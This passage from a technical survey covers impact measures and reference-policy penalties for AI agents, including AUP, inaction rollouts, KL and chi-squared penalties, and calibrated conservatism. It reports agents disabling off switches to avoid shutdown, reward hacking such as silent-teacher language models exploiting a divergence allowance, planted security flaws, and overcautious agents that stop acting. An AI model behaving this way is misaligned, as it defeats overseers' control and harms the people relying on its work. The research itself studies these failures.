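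Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, on which it could earn 10, 6 and 4 points after a no-op, or 11, 2 and 4 after walking through a vase. The absolute differences are 1, 4 and 0, which add up to 5. Dividing this by the sum of the no-op values, 20, gives 0.25. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent loses about 0.17 points of reward for that step.

The denominator, called the *scale term*, is needed because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 leaves the goals the same but makes the differences 100 times as large, and dividing by the scale term cancels this out. Dividing doesn't cancel a constant added to the auxiliary rewards, because the constant raises the denominator but leaves the differences unchanged. The designer can avoid this by using the penalty for some mild action as the scale term.

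The scale term also makes λ easier to interpret. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. It can't collect auxiliary reward after that, so every Q-value for the final action is zero. The numerator then equals the denominator, and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the system runs. It adjusts λ using conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for controlling error rates, and obtains a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps designers choose λ, but they still have to choose the baseline action.

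### Harm that arrives late

Comparing one step at a time can miss harm that takes several steps to happen. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step after the drop, the vase is in mid-air in the actual world and still in the agent's hand in the baseline, but it is intact in both. The next baseline starts from the actual world, so the vase falls in that baseline too. It then breaks in both worlds, and the penalty when it breaks is zero.

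Deviation measures based on options look ahead to some extent. If the agent drops a vase that nobody can catch, it immediately loses every option that needs an intact vase, and relative reachability counts that loss right away. These measures don't capture the harm when the agent could still prevent it but will not. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt could take it off a moment later, so it has lost almost no options yet.

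Turner and colleagues work through a case of this type, in which an agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step onward, and so will disable the switch then. The difference is only 1, but an agent that kept doing nothing would be off, with a value of 0, so the difference should be 250.

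### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The measure then compares two predicted futures, as follows:

1. Take the actual state sₜ that the latest action produced, and the stepwise baseline state bₜ.
2. Apply the no-op rule T∅ to each state repeatedly, which gives one future for each.
3. At every step of both futures, calculate the value V, such as the reachability of some state or the reward available on an auxiliary goal.
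4. Combine the values along each future into one number and compare the two numbers.

Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step. This is simple, but it misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a weighted average over all later steps, which they call the *rollout value*:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s) + γ · V(T∅(s)) + γ² · V(T∅²(s)) + … ]

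The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. Everything after the first term is the same sum started one step later and multiplied by γ, so in a world without chance the formula becomes recursive:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(T∅(s))

The deviation measure then uses RV wherever it previously used V.

Suppose V is 1 while a vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent puts the vase on a belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. The broken state has a rollout value of 0. The state one step earlier has a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and the state one step before that has a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In the baseline future the vase never goes on the belt, so its rollout value is 1. The difference of 0.81 counts against the agent as soon as it puts the vase on the belt, before the vase breaks. If the vase took 20 steps to break, the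 difference would be only about 0.12, so a low discount factor makes the penalty for slow harm small.

*Low impact agency* says that the rollout must be long enough to include an action's delayed effects. But the longer it runs, the more the two futures differ for reasons nobody cares about. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment even ordinary movement leads to a different future from standing still, so every action gets a large penalty. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designer lowers λ enough to let it move, is also free to cause real damage. They think this matters most when the environment is sensitive to actions that many tasks require, such as moving. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, is less of a problem for the agent's normal work.

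They also object that an inaction rollout assumes the agent does nothing after its latest action. An agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a rollout, so the rollout predicts a fall that the agent would have avoided. They suggest predicting with another policy, such as the one the agent is following.

Rollouts also include other people's reactions in the penalty. A rollout from the moment a system opens a road would include the houses that families will build along it. The system incurs the penalty for those houses once, when it opens the road, and afterwards has no reason to stop families from building them. Before opening the road, however, it has a reason to choose actions that people will respond to less, or to take steps that limit their responses.

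### The open door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper on future tasks that rollouts do not fully solve the problem of delayed harm. In their example, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards, so the door stays open and the vase breaks. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for the vase whether or not it is about to close the door. Once it is outside, the default future already contains a broken vase, so going straight to the store adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and does not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open. If the measure penalises any change and not only losses, closing the door adds a penalty,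 because it saves a vase that would have broken by default.

The initial inaction baseline does reward closing the door, because if the agent had never left the house, the door would be shut and the vase intact.

Krakovna's post gives a more serious example, in which a car has to drive from point A to point B along a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless it acts again. On the way, it comes to a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car takes the no-op, it runs the light and hits the pedestrian.

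Suppose the car gains 100 points for reaching B, loses 2 for the delay if it stops at the light, and loses 40 for hitting the pedestrian, with no other effects counted. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the car loses the 40 points as soon as it accelerates, because the rollout predicts the collision. Running the light is then the default, so if the car does that, it loses nothing more and ends with 60. If it stops, it does not get the 40 points back, so it ends with 58. If the rule penalises any change from the default, stopping loses the car another 40 points, because saving the pedestrian counts as just as large a change as killing them, and it ends with 18.

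The initial inaction baseline compares the car with one that never left A, and in that world the pedestrian is unharmed. The car loses 40 points if it runs the light and avoids that loss if it stops.

| Baseline and rule | Points for running the light | Points for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, penalising only losses | 60 | 58 |
| Stepwise inaction, penalising any change | 60 | 18 |
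| Initial inaction | 60 | 98 |

Raising the penalty for the predicted collision from 40 points to 150 does not help. The car with the stepwise baseline then never sets off, because it would incur the penalty even if it planned to stop.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a rollout based on the agent's own policy, which would help only in part. A car that is going to stop would no longer be penalized for accelerating. But once the car is moving, running the light is still the same as doing nothing, so it incurs no penalty, while stopping still incurs a penalty of 2 points. Unless something bound the car to its plan to stop, it would do better to abandon the plan at the light.

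Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, took the example as evidence that impact measures need to account for what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure is supposed to distinguish these cases. The baseline is supposed to give the agent a reason to undo a delayed effect in either case.

### A tradeoff between delayed harm and offsetting

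The Vika post describes a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. An agent has a reason to prevent harm it has set in motion only if the measure keeps comparing the world with one where the agent never did so. But the same comparison gives the agent a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes both incentives. The starting state baseline avoids the tradeoff, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people.

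The agent should undo effects that are only a means to its task, such as the open door, but not those that are the task's purpose, such as the unbroken vase. Lindner and colleagues explain why a reward often doesn't capture this difference. Designers usually reward the event that marks completion, such as removing the vase from the belt. They don't reward the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as having an unbroken vase, because there are too many to list. The impact measure still penalises those consequences.

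Another commenter, Adam Shimi, suggested comparing both possible next states with the current one. A collision changes the current state more than braking does, so the car would brake. Turner liked the idea but pointed out a serious drawback. The agent is on in the current state and can avoid being switched off, so letting someone switch it off would count as a very large change.

### Krakovna's proposal

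Krakovna proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline, allowing offsetting, and relying on the task reward to prevent the undesirable kind of offsetting. She concedes that a task reward cannot list everything the agent should avoid. But the reward is supposed to describe what the agent should achieve, so it seems reasonable to expect it to cover the effects that are part of the task.

The designer can reward every state in which the task stays done, instead of the moment of completion. Suppose the agent has rescued the vase with 15 steps left. It receives r points for each step on which the vase is intact, and loses c points for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it stands still, it earns 15(r − c). If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks 3 steps later, it earns 3(r − c). Standing still is better whenever r is greater than c. With r = 3 and c = 1, for example,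 the totals are 30 and 6. If r is less than c, the agent does best by never rescuing the vase, a failure that the designer can easily notice.

Where such a reward is not feasible, Krakovna suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the measure starts a new inaction baseline from that moment, with the vase safely beside the belt. The agent is then penalized for putting the vase back but not for leaving it there. She stresses that the rewarded state is only the starting point for a new prediction. If it stayed fixed as the baseline, it would work like a starting state baseline and give the agent a reason to interfere.

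Restarting has a weakness like that of the stepwise baseline, because each restart makes any harm already in motion part of the default. If the agent reaches the store and collects its reward before the wind knocks over the vase, the new baseline will contain the broken vase. Krakovna therefore keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. The method also depends on rewards being rare and coming only for completing the task. If the designer adds small rewards for progress at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline.

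Going back to the initial inaction baseline also loses the stepwise baseline's *Markov property*, which here means that the penalty can be calculated from the previous state and the latest action without knowing how the agent got there. The initial inaction baseline compares states at the same time step, so the penalty also depends on how much time has passed. An agent in the same room could incur different penalties at step 5 and step 50. This makes training harder because standard reinforcement learning methods, which learn how good each state is, rely on the state containing everything relevant to future rewards.

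Krakovna offers two ways to restore the property. The designer can pick one random state from the inaction future that begins at deployment and use it as the baseline throughout, or calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under inaction. A commenter, Flo, doubted that the second method would simplify training, because the penalty would depend on the agent's whole policy. Krakovna answered that one could choose a random number of steps, run both policies for that long and compare the results. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts require only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

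### Objections to the proposal

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete. One is that such a state may have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept them. Suppose an agent keeps a flooded cellar dry with a pump that fills the kitchen with fumes. At each step, it earns r points because the cellar is dry, loses c because the cellar would otherwise be flooded, and loses a further e because of the fumes. It will keep the pump running whenever r is greater than c + e. To make it stop when the fumes are too harmful, the designer would have to set r between c and c + e, which requires a good estimate of both penalties beforehand.

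This objection is weaker where the agent can remove the harm without undoing the task. If it can clear the fumes by opening a window, it has a reason to, because it avoids the penalty e and keeps the reward for a dry cellar. Any impact penalty also fails if the task reward is large enough, whatever the baseline. Krakovna's proposal makes this problem harder to manage because it sets a minimum for the reward.

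The objection about tasks without a clear end is more damaging. In many tasks the agent earns reward bit by bit, as when it runs a chemical plant and its reward depends on the production rate. Production is never finished, so the designer can't reward the agent for staying in a finished state. Restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns reward doesn't help either, because the baseline would then restart at every step.

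Finally, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown. With r = 3 and c = 1, an agent that has rescued the vase gains 2 points on every later step, so it would lose 200 points if it were switched off with 100 steps left. If the rescue were rewarded only once, the agent would have nothing left to earn. A deviation measure that penalises any change may discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, but the penalty now has to outweigh the continuing reward.

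Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. They sketch one based on a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The vase is unbroken because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent would have to leave it unbroken. The door was open before the agent reached the store, so arriving did not cause that, and the agent could close it. This baseline requires a causal graph and a definite goal, and extending it to tasks without such a goal remains an open problem. It would also protect harmful consequences of the goal, such as fumes from a pump started to keep the cellar dry.

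*Low impact agency* considers a compromise between the two inaction baselines, in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. If the period covers the whole drive, the car stops at the red light because a plan that runs it would incur the 40-point penalty. But within that period the agent has the same incentive to offset as with the initial inaction baseline. If the period is long enough to include both the rescue of the vase and its return to the belt, the agent again has a reason to put it back. The measure also still misses harm that appears after the period ends.

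## Comparing with a chosen default policy instead of inaction

Every inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is a reasonable default, which is false in a moving vehicle. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it while driving safely. They suggest using a better default, such as following the road, but expect such a default to be hard to define independently of the task.

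### The cost of steering

A penalty on any change also penalizes the agent for staying on the road. Suppose the bends are so tight that missing one steering action puts the car in a ditch, and the agent has an AUP penalty with three auxiliary goals. After steering, it could earn 20 points across the three goals, including 4 from a goal that requires a full cup of coffee. After a no-op, it could earn 2 points in total, with none from the coffee goal.

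The difference is 18, and dividing it by the no-op total of 2 gives 9. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 6 points for steering round the bend. It loses them again at every bend, because each new baseline contains a new crash. If the task reward per bend is less than that, the agent scores higher by letting the car go into the ditch.

Spilling the coffee lowers the penalty, because it brings the points the agent could still earn slightly closer to what it could earn after a wreck. The agent could then earn only 16 points after steering, so the difference falls to 14 and the penalty to about 4.7 points. A rule that penalises only losses would not penalise steering, but it would not penalise spilling the coffee either.

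An alternative baseline replaces the no-op with the action that a default policy π′ would take from the same state. Here π′ follows the road, and the deviation measure and λ are the same as before. Steering matches the default, so it receives no penalty. Spilling the coffee loses 4 points out of a default total of 20, which gives a penalty of 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13 points.

A better default can also solve the red-light problem, in which a car that accelerates and then does nothing hits a pedestrian. If π′ stops at red lights, a prediction based on π′ contains no collision, so the car is not penalized for setting off. If it then runs the light, it departs from the default and loses the 40 points. But a policy that only follows the road would run the light, so whoever writes the default has to account for traffic lights and pedestrians too.

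### Who supplies the default

An engineer can write the default policy from expert knowledge of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest this for tasks that require continuous control, but warn that it can take a long time and is not always feasible. They consider the problem open and say it must be solved before impact measures can be used in such tasks. Part of the difficulty is that a stepwise baseline starts from whatever state the agent has reached, so an engineer writing a default policy for driving needs to know how to drive safely from the middle of a skid that the agent caused, as well as on an empty road.

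Rohin Shah proposed using what a person expected the agent to do as the baseline, to explain what people mean by "impactful" rather than to design a penalty. People don't expect a stranger to steal their wallet, so a theft counts as a large impact, as it does under the stepwise inaction baseline. The two baselines disagree about traffic. Under the inaction baseline, the default is that all the other drivers fall unconscious and the roads fill with wrecks, so every driver who stays awake has an enormous effect on you. Under Shah's baseline, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls unconscious has a large one.

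Krakovna answered that the initial inaction baseline would compare each driver with one who never left the garage. Shah objected that the roads would then always be empty by default, so being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour would constantly count as an impact on you. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, since human lives aren't divided into episodes with a starting step.

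Krakovna also argued that Shah's baseline is a counterfactual too, because someone has to model how the world would have unfolded as expected. The information must come from the person affected, is subjective and hard to collect, and may not exist. A person can be surprised by what someone does and still feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to code the idea, and said that perhaps no natural baseline exists.

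Turner suggested training a simpler policy and using its action as the default at each step. This policy would capture what normally happens, and the main agent would improve on it while being penalised for departing from it. Nobody has to write the policy by hand or ask people what they expected, but the designer still has to decide what normal behaviour is in order to train it, and it is doubtful that anyone can do that without a value judgement. The main agent also receives no penalty for causing the same harm as the simpler policy. If a simple delivery robot scrapes the walls at every corner, the advanced one can do the same without a penalty.

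### A penalty on distance from a reference policy

Developers of language models have used a similar idea on a large scale. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards, subtracting a penalty when its behaviour departs from that of the earlier model. The earlier model, whose behaviour is trusted, is the *reference policy*. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) reported in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models of that time were trained with such a penalty.

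The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If π(a) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a, and ρ(a) is the probability that the reference policy takes it, then

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The natural logarithm gives the result in units called *nats*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder, and the reference policy asks before deleting anything in 90% of cases and deletes straight away in 10%. A trained policy that does each half the time has a divergence of

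0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

A policy that always deletes has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If the reference policy never deleted, the divergence would be infinite for any policy that sometimes did, so no finite reward could justify deleting.

With a finite divergence, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to ρ(a) × e^(reward/λ). If λ is 1 and deleting without asking earns 3 points more than asking, deleting gets a weight of 0.1 × 20.1, or about 2, against 0.9 for asking. The trained assistant then deletes without asking in about 69% of cases.

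The KL penalty measures how unusual the behaviour is, whereas an impact measure tracks how much the world changes. The KL penalty for always deleting is 2.3 nats whether the folder contains duplicates or the only copy of a company's accounts. If the reference policy deleted half the time, the penalty would fall to 0.7 nats, again whatever the folder contained. An impact measure would penalise the loss of the accounts far more than the loss of the duplicates. However, the KL penalty is much easier to compute, because it requires only the two policies' probabilities and no prediction of what would have happened otherwise.

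### Small changes in behaviour, large changes in the world

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that two policies can be close in the actions they take but far apart in the states they lead to. In one of its simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The reward used in training favours saving money on insulin, while the true reward reflects the patients' health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the small differences accumulate until the patients' glucose is far outside the healthy range.

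They therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ (share under π)² / (share under ρ) − 1

where the sum runs over every combination of state and action. To simplify, suppose there are only two states, and patients under the reference policy spend 5% of the time at dangerous glucose levels. If a trained policy raises this to 50%, the KL divergence between the shares is about 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence about 4.3. If it raises it to 100%, KL reaches 3 and chi-squared reaches 19. The chi-squared penalty grows much faster as the policy moves into states that the reference rarely visits.

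Laidlaw and colleagues call the reward that the designer wrote or learned the *proxy*, and contrast it with the true reward, which nobody can write down. They assume that the two have a positive correlation r across the states and actions of the reference policy, and define *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns. If the trained policy only does things that the reference policy sometimes does, they prove that

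gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy could do worse than the reference policy. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a bound in general.

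They compared the penalties in several simulations. Each score below is the median true reward from five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic restrictions | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
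| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes. With the KL penalty on actions, however, the glucose and pandemic policies did little or no better than the reference, so the penalty prevented improvement as well as disaster. The chi-squared penalty allowed most of the possible improvement in glucose control. The table overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the value of λ that gave the most true reward, which a designer could not identify without knowing the true reward. The occupancy penalties did work over a wider range of λ, so a poor choice of λ would do less harm.

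For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising the reply and penalising the occupancy measure are equivalent. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty raised the score from the reference policy's 16.4 to 16.9, and the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.8, while training with no penalty cut it to 9.2. The "true reward" in this test was a larger reward model, which the researchers found that enough optimisation could also exploit. They expected penalties on replies and on occupancy measures to diverge once language models acted over many turns or used tools, as the office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* do.

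Even an occupancy penalty does not measure impact, because it penalizes a harmless state that the reference policy rarely visits as much as an equally rare disaster. If it covers only states and not actions, it also gives no penalty to an agent that prevents every accident and then causes just as many itself. Comparing whole distributions of outcomes has the same problem.

### When the reference is an imitation

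Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance from a reference policy that they can run. Often the trusted policy is human behaviour, and the reference is a model trained to imitate it. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to this model doesn't guarantee staying close to what humans would do.

Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, but a model trained on the operator's records assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. The divergence of the operator from the model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the model is an excellent imitation by the usual standard. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operator, because it sometimes presses the button.

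A careful imitator has a good reason for that 1%. It has seen only a limited set of situations, and it can't exclude every action that the people would avoid in a new one. The mathematical argument considers an ideal imitator, which weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the behaviour it has observed and gives shorter programs more weight. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people well.
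2. Add an instruction to switch to collecting as much reward as possible once some event occurs that has never occurred before.
3. Until that event, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour the original over the altered one.
4. The altered program is longer, so the imitator gives it less weight, but only by a factor of 2 for each extra bit of length.
5. After the event, the agent can behave as the altered program predicts, and its total divergence from the imitator is limited by that loss of weight.

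If the extra instruction takes 30 bits to describe, switching to it adds about 30 bits, or 21 nats, to the agent's divergence from the default policy. This increase happens only once, however long the agent keeps collecting reward afterwards. An instruction to collect as much reward as possible takes few bits to describe, so switching to it adds little divergence. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

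The proof concerns an imitator that no computer could run. It matters only if collecting nearly the maximum reward is harmful, a claim the researchers support with earlier theoretical work. They also ran an experiment with an ordinary language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the trained agent played a teacher whose reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers allowed the agent a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats from the original model over a conversation.

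The agents learned to send empty messages, because an empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silent turns. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in about 89% of comparisons.

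A policy that always follows some pattern has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference, where p is the probability that the reference produces that pattern. An allowance of 10 nats is therefore enough for a pattern that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data. They conclude that the agents were probably further from the human data than from the model. The evidence comes from six successful training runs on one model, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, but the runs show that a fairly tight limit can allow behaviour that no one would have chosen.

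The experiment also suggests that developers should limit the total divergence rather than the average per word. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the average divergence per word was lower.

The chi-squared divergence would penalize such a switch much more heavily. For a pattern with reference probability p it equals 1/p − 1, so a pattern with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this. A chi-squared penalty would still give little protection where the imitation assigns substantial probability to a harmful action.

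Their remedy is to use a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. Suppose three models put the chance of deleting a folder without asking at 10%, 3% and 0%, and the chance of asking first at 90%, 97% and 100%. The imitator gives deleting 0% and asking first 90%, and requests help from a person the remaining 10% of the time. As long as one of the models is correct, the imitator's probabilities for actions are never higher than the true ones, so any limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves.

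This turns "don't do anything I wouldn't do" into "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent sometimes can't act, and somebody has to be available when it asks for help, though in theory these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to use a handful of trained models instead where a catastrophe is possible. All of these guarantees also depend on the reference policy staying fixed, but a developer can replace it during training.

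### A designated safe action

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, returns to the AUP penalty and adapts it to language-model agents. It requires neither a full default policy nor a model of the world. In each situation s, the designer designates one baseline action a₀, such as deferring to a person. The main agent proposes several actions, including a₀, and gives each a usefulness score U. Several overseers, which can be weaker language models, then score the same actions. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, the penalty is

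Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

and the system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a). The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. An action is penalised when their scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline, in either direction, so an action that they consider safer than the baseline also incurs a penalty.

The designer chooses a target rate of harm, α, and the system adjusts λ after each decision. If the loss ℓ is 1 when the decision turned out to be harmful and 0 when it didn't, the rule is

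new λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α)

where η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.3 and a target of 10%, each harmful decision raises λ by 0.27 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.03. These changes cancel out when one decision in ten is harmful. If harm is more frequent, λ rises and the system chooses the baseline more often.

This rule gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on which situations arise or in what order. Let λ̄ be the penalty weight above which the system always chooses the baseline, and λ₀ the weight it starts with. After n decisions, the average loss is at most

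α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n

If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/n. After 300 decisions, a system with a 10% target is certain to have a harm rate below 13.7%, and this bound gets closer to 10% as n grows.

The guarantee requires the baseline action to be safe, meaning that it never causes a loss. The proof relies on losses stopping once λ is above λ̄, because the system then takes only the baseline action. Suppose the baseline causes harm in 15% of cases and the target is 10%. The system can then take only the baseline action and still miss the target. The weight λ keeps rising, by 0.015 per decision on average, which makes the system favor the harmful baseline even more strongly. On the winding road with a no-op as the baseline, each crash would raise λ, making the system more likely to choose the no-op and crash again.

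Overman and Bayati tested the method on programming tasks and on text-based adventure games with ethical choices. In the programming tasks, the most thorough of several proposed solutions sometimes contained a deliberate security flaw. The table gives the rates for the programming tasks and one of the games.

| Setting | Harmful decisions, programming | Tasks solved, programming | Ethical violations, game |
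|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Target 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% |

The realised rates stayed close to the targets, but in programming, the system with a 5% target solved only about half as many tasks as it did with no penalty, and only slightly more than if it had always taken the baseline. In a simpler version of the test, where the baseline was to defer, a 5% target led the system to defer on about two thirds of the tasks.

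The baseline was safe in both settings because the researchers had the information needed to make it safe. In the programming test, it was a minimal solution that never contained a planted flaw. The games offer no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline's loss was zero by definition, even when every option was bad. The guarantee therefore covers only avoidable violations, and it requires someone to have identified the violations first.

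Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline in the programming test, three of them based on the overseers' scores. With a 10% target, the realised rates ranged from 9.8% to 11.1%. This suggests the method can tolerate some variation among sensible baselines, but none of the four was deliberately harmful.

The system must also learn whether each decision did harm. The researchers knew where the flaws were, but a company might not discover one for months, and λ would fall in the meantime as if the decision had been harmless. The proof still holds if delays have a fixed maximum and random errors average out to zero. If the system consistently misses harm, however, the true rate can stay above the target permanently. Overman and Bayati add that limiting the long-run rate is a poor safeguard against very rare catastrophes, because even one may be unacceptable.

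Deferring is a plausible safe action for an assistant that edits code, because the edits can wait until a person answers. For a car on a winding road, deferring has the same result as the no-op unless some other policy keeps the car on the road until a person answers.

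## What experiments show about the different baselines

Most of the evidence on how baselines behave comes from experiments in small grid worlds between 2018 and 2020. These experiments confirmed that a starting state baseline can make an agent interfere and that an initial inaction baseline can make it offset. The stepwise baseline did best, but its main weakness is that an agent may not prevent harm it has already set in motion, and none of the experiments tested for this.

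### The 2019 comparison

Krakovna and colleagues made the most direct comparison in the 2019 version of their 2018 paper. They paired each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied whether states that take longer to reach count as less reachable (discounting), and whether the penalty covers only losses or any change. They excluded undiscounted attainable utility because its values didn't settle during training. This left eight penalties for each baseline.

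The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and updates it with experience. It trained for 10,000 episodes, gradually exploring less over the first 9,000 and following its best estimates for the last 1,000. The researchers ran every combination with 20 random seeds and eight penalty weights. For each penalty in each world, they kept the weight with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes. The performance score, which the agent never saw, reflected both whether it did the task and whether it did so safely. On the rescaled version of this score, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour the world was meant to expose.

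The sushi world tests for interference and the vase world for offsetting. The box world tests whether the agent prefers a small irreversible change to a large one. Turner and colleagues designed a fourth world, in which an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch.

| World | Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
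|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Starting state | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Sushi | Initial inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vase | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vase | Initial inaction | Pass only if undiscounted | Pass only if undiscounted and counting only losses | Fail if counting any change; mixed if counting only losses |
| Vase | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
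| Box | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Box | Initial inaction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Box | Stepwise inaction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Off switch | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Off switch | Initial inaction | Pass | Pass only if counting any change | Pass only if counting any change |
| Off switch | Stepwise inaction | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting state baseline, whichever settings the researchers used. In the vase world, most penalties with the initial inaction baseline scored 0. Undiscounted relative reachability was an exception when it counted only losses, because it doesn't penalize taking the vase off the belt. The agent also sometimes avoided offsetting when attainable utility counted only losses. This surprised the researchers, who thought the agent had probably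 not finished learning.

Unreachability scored 0 in the box world with every baseline, while the other two measures came close to 1. The box moves only when the agent pushes it, so the starting state and initial inaction baselines are identical there.

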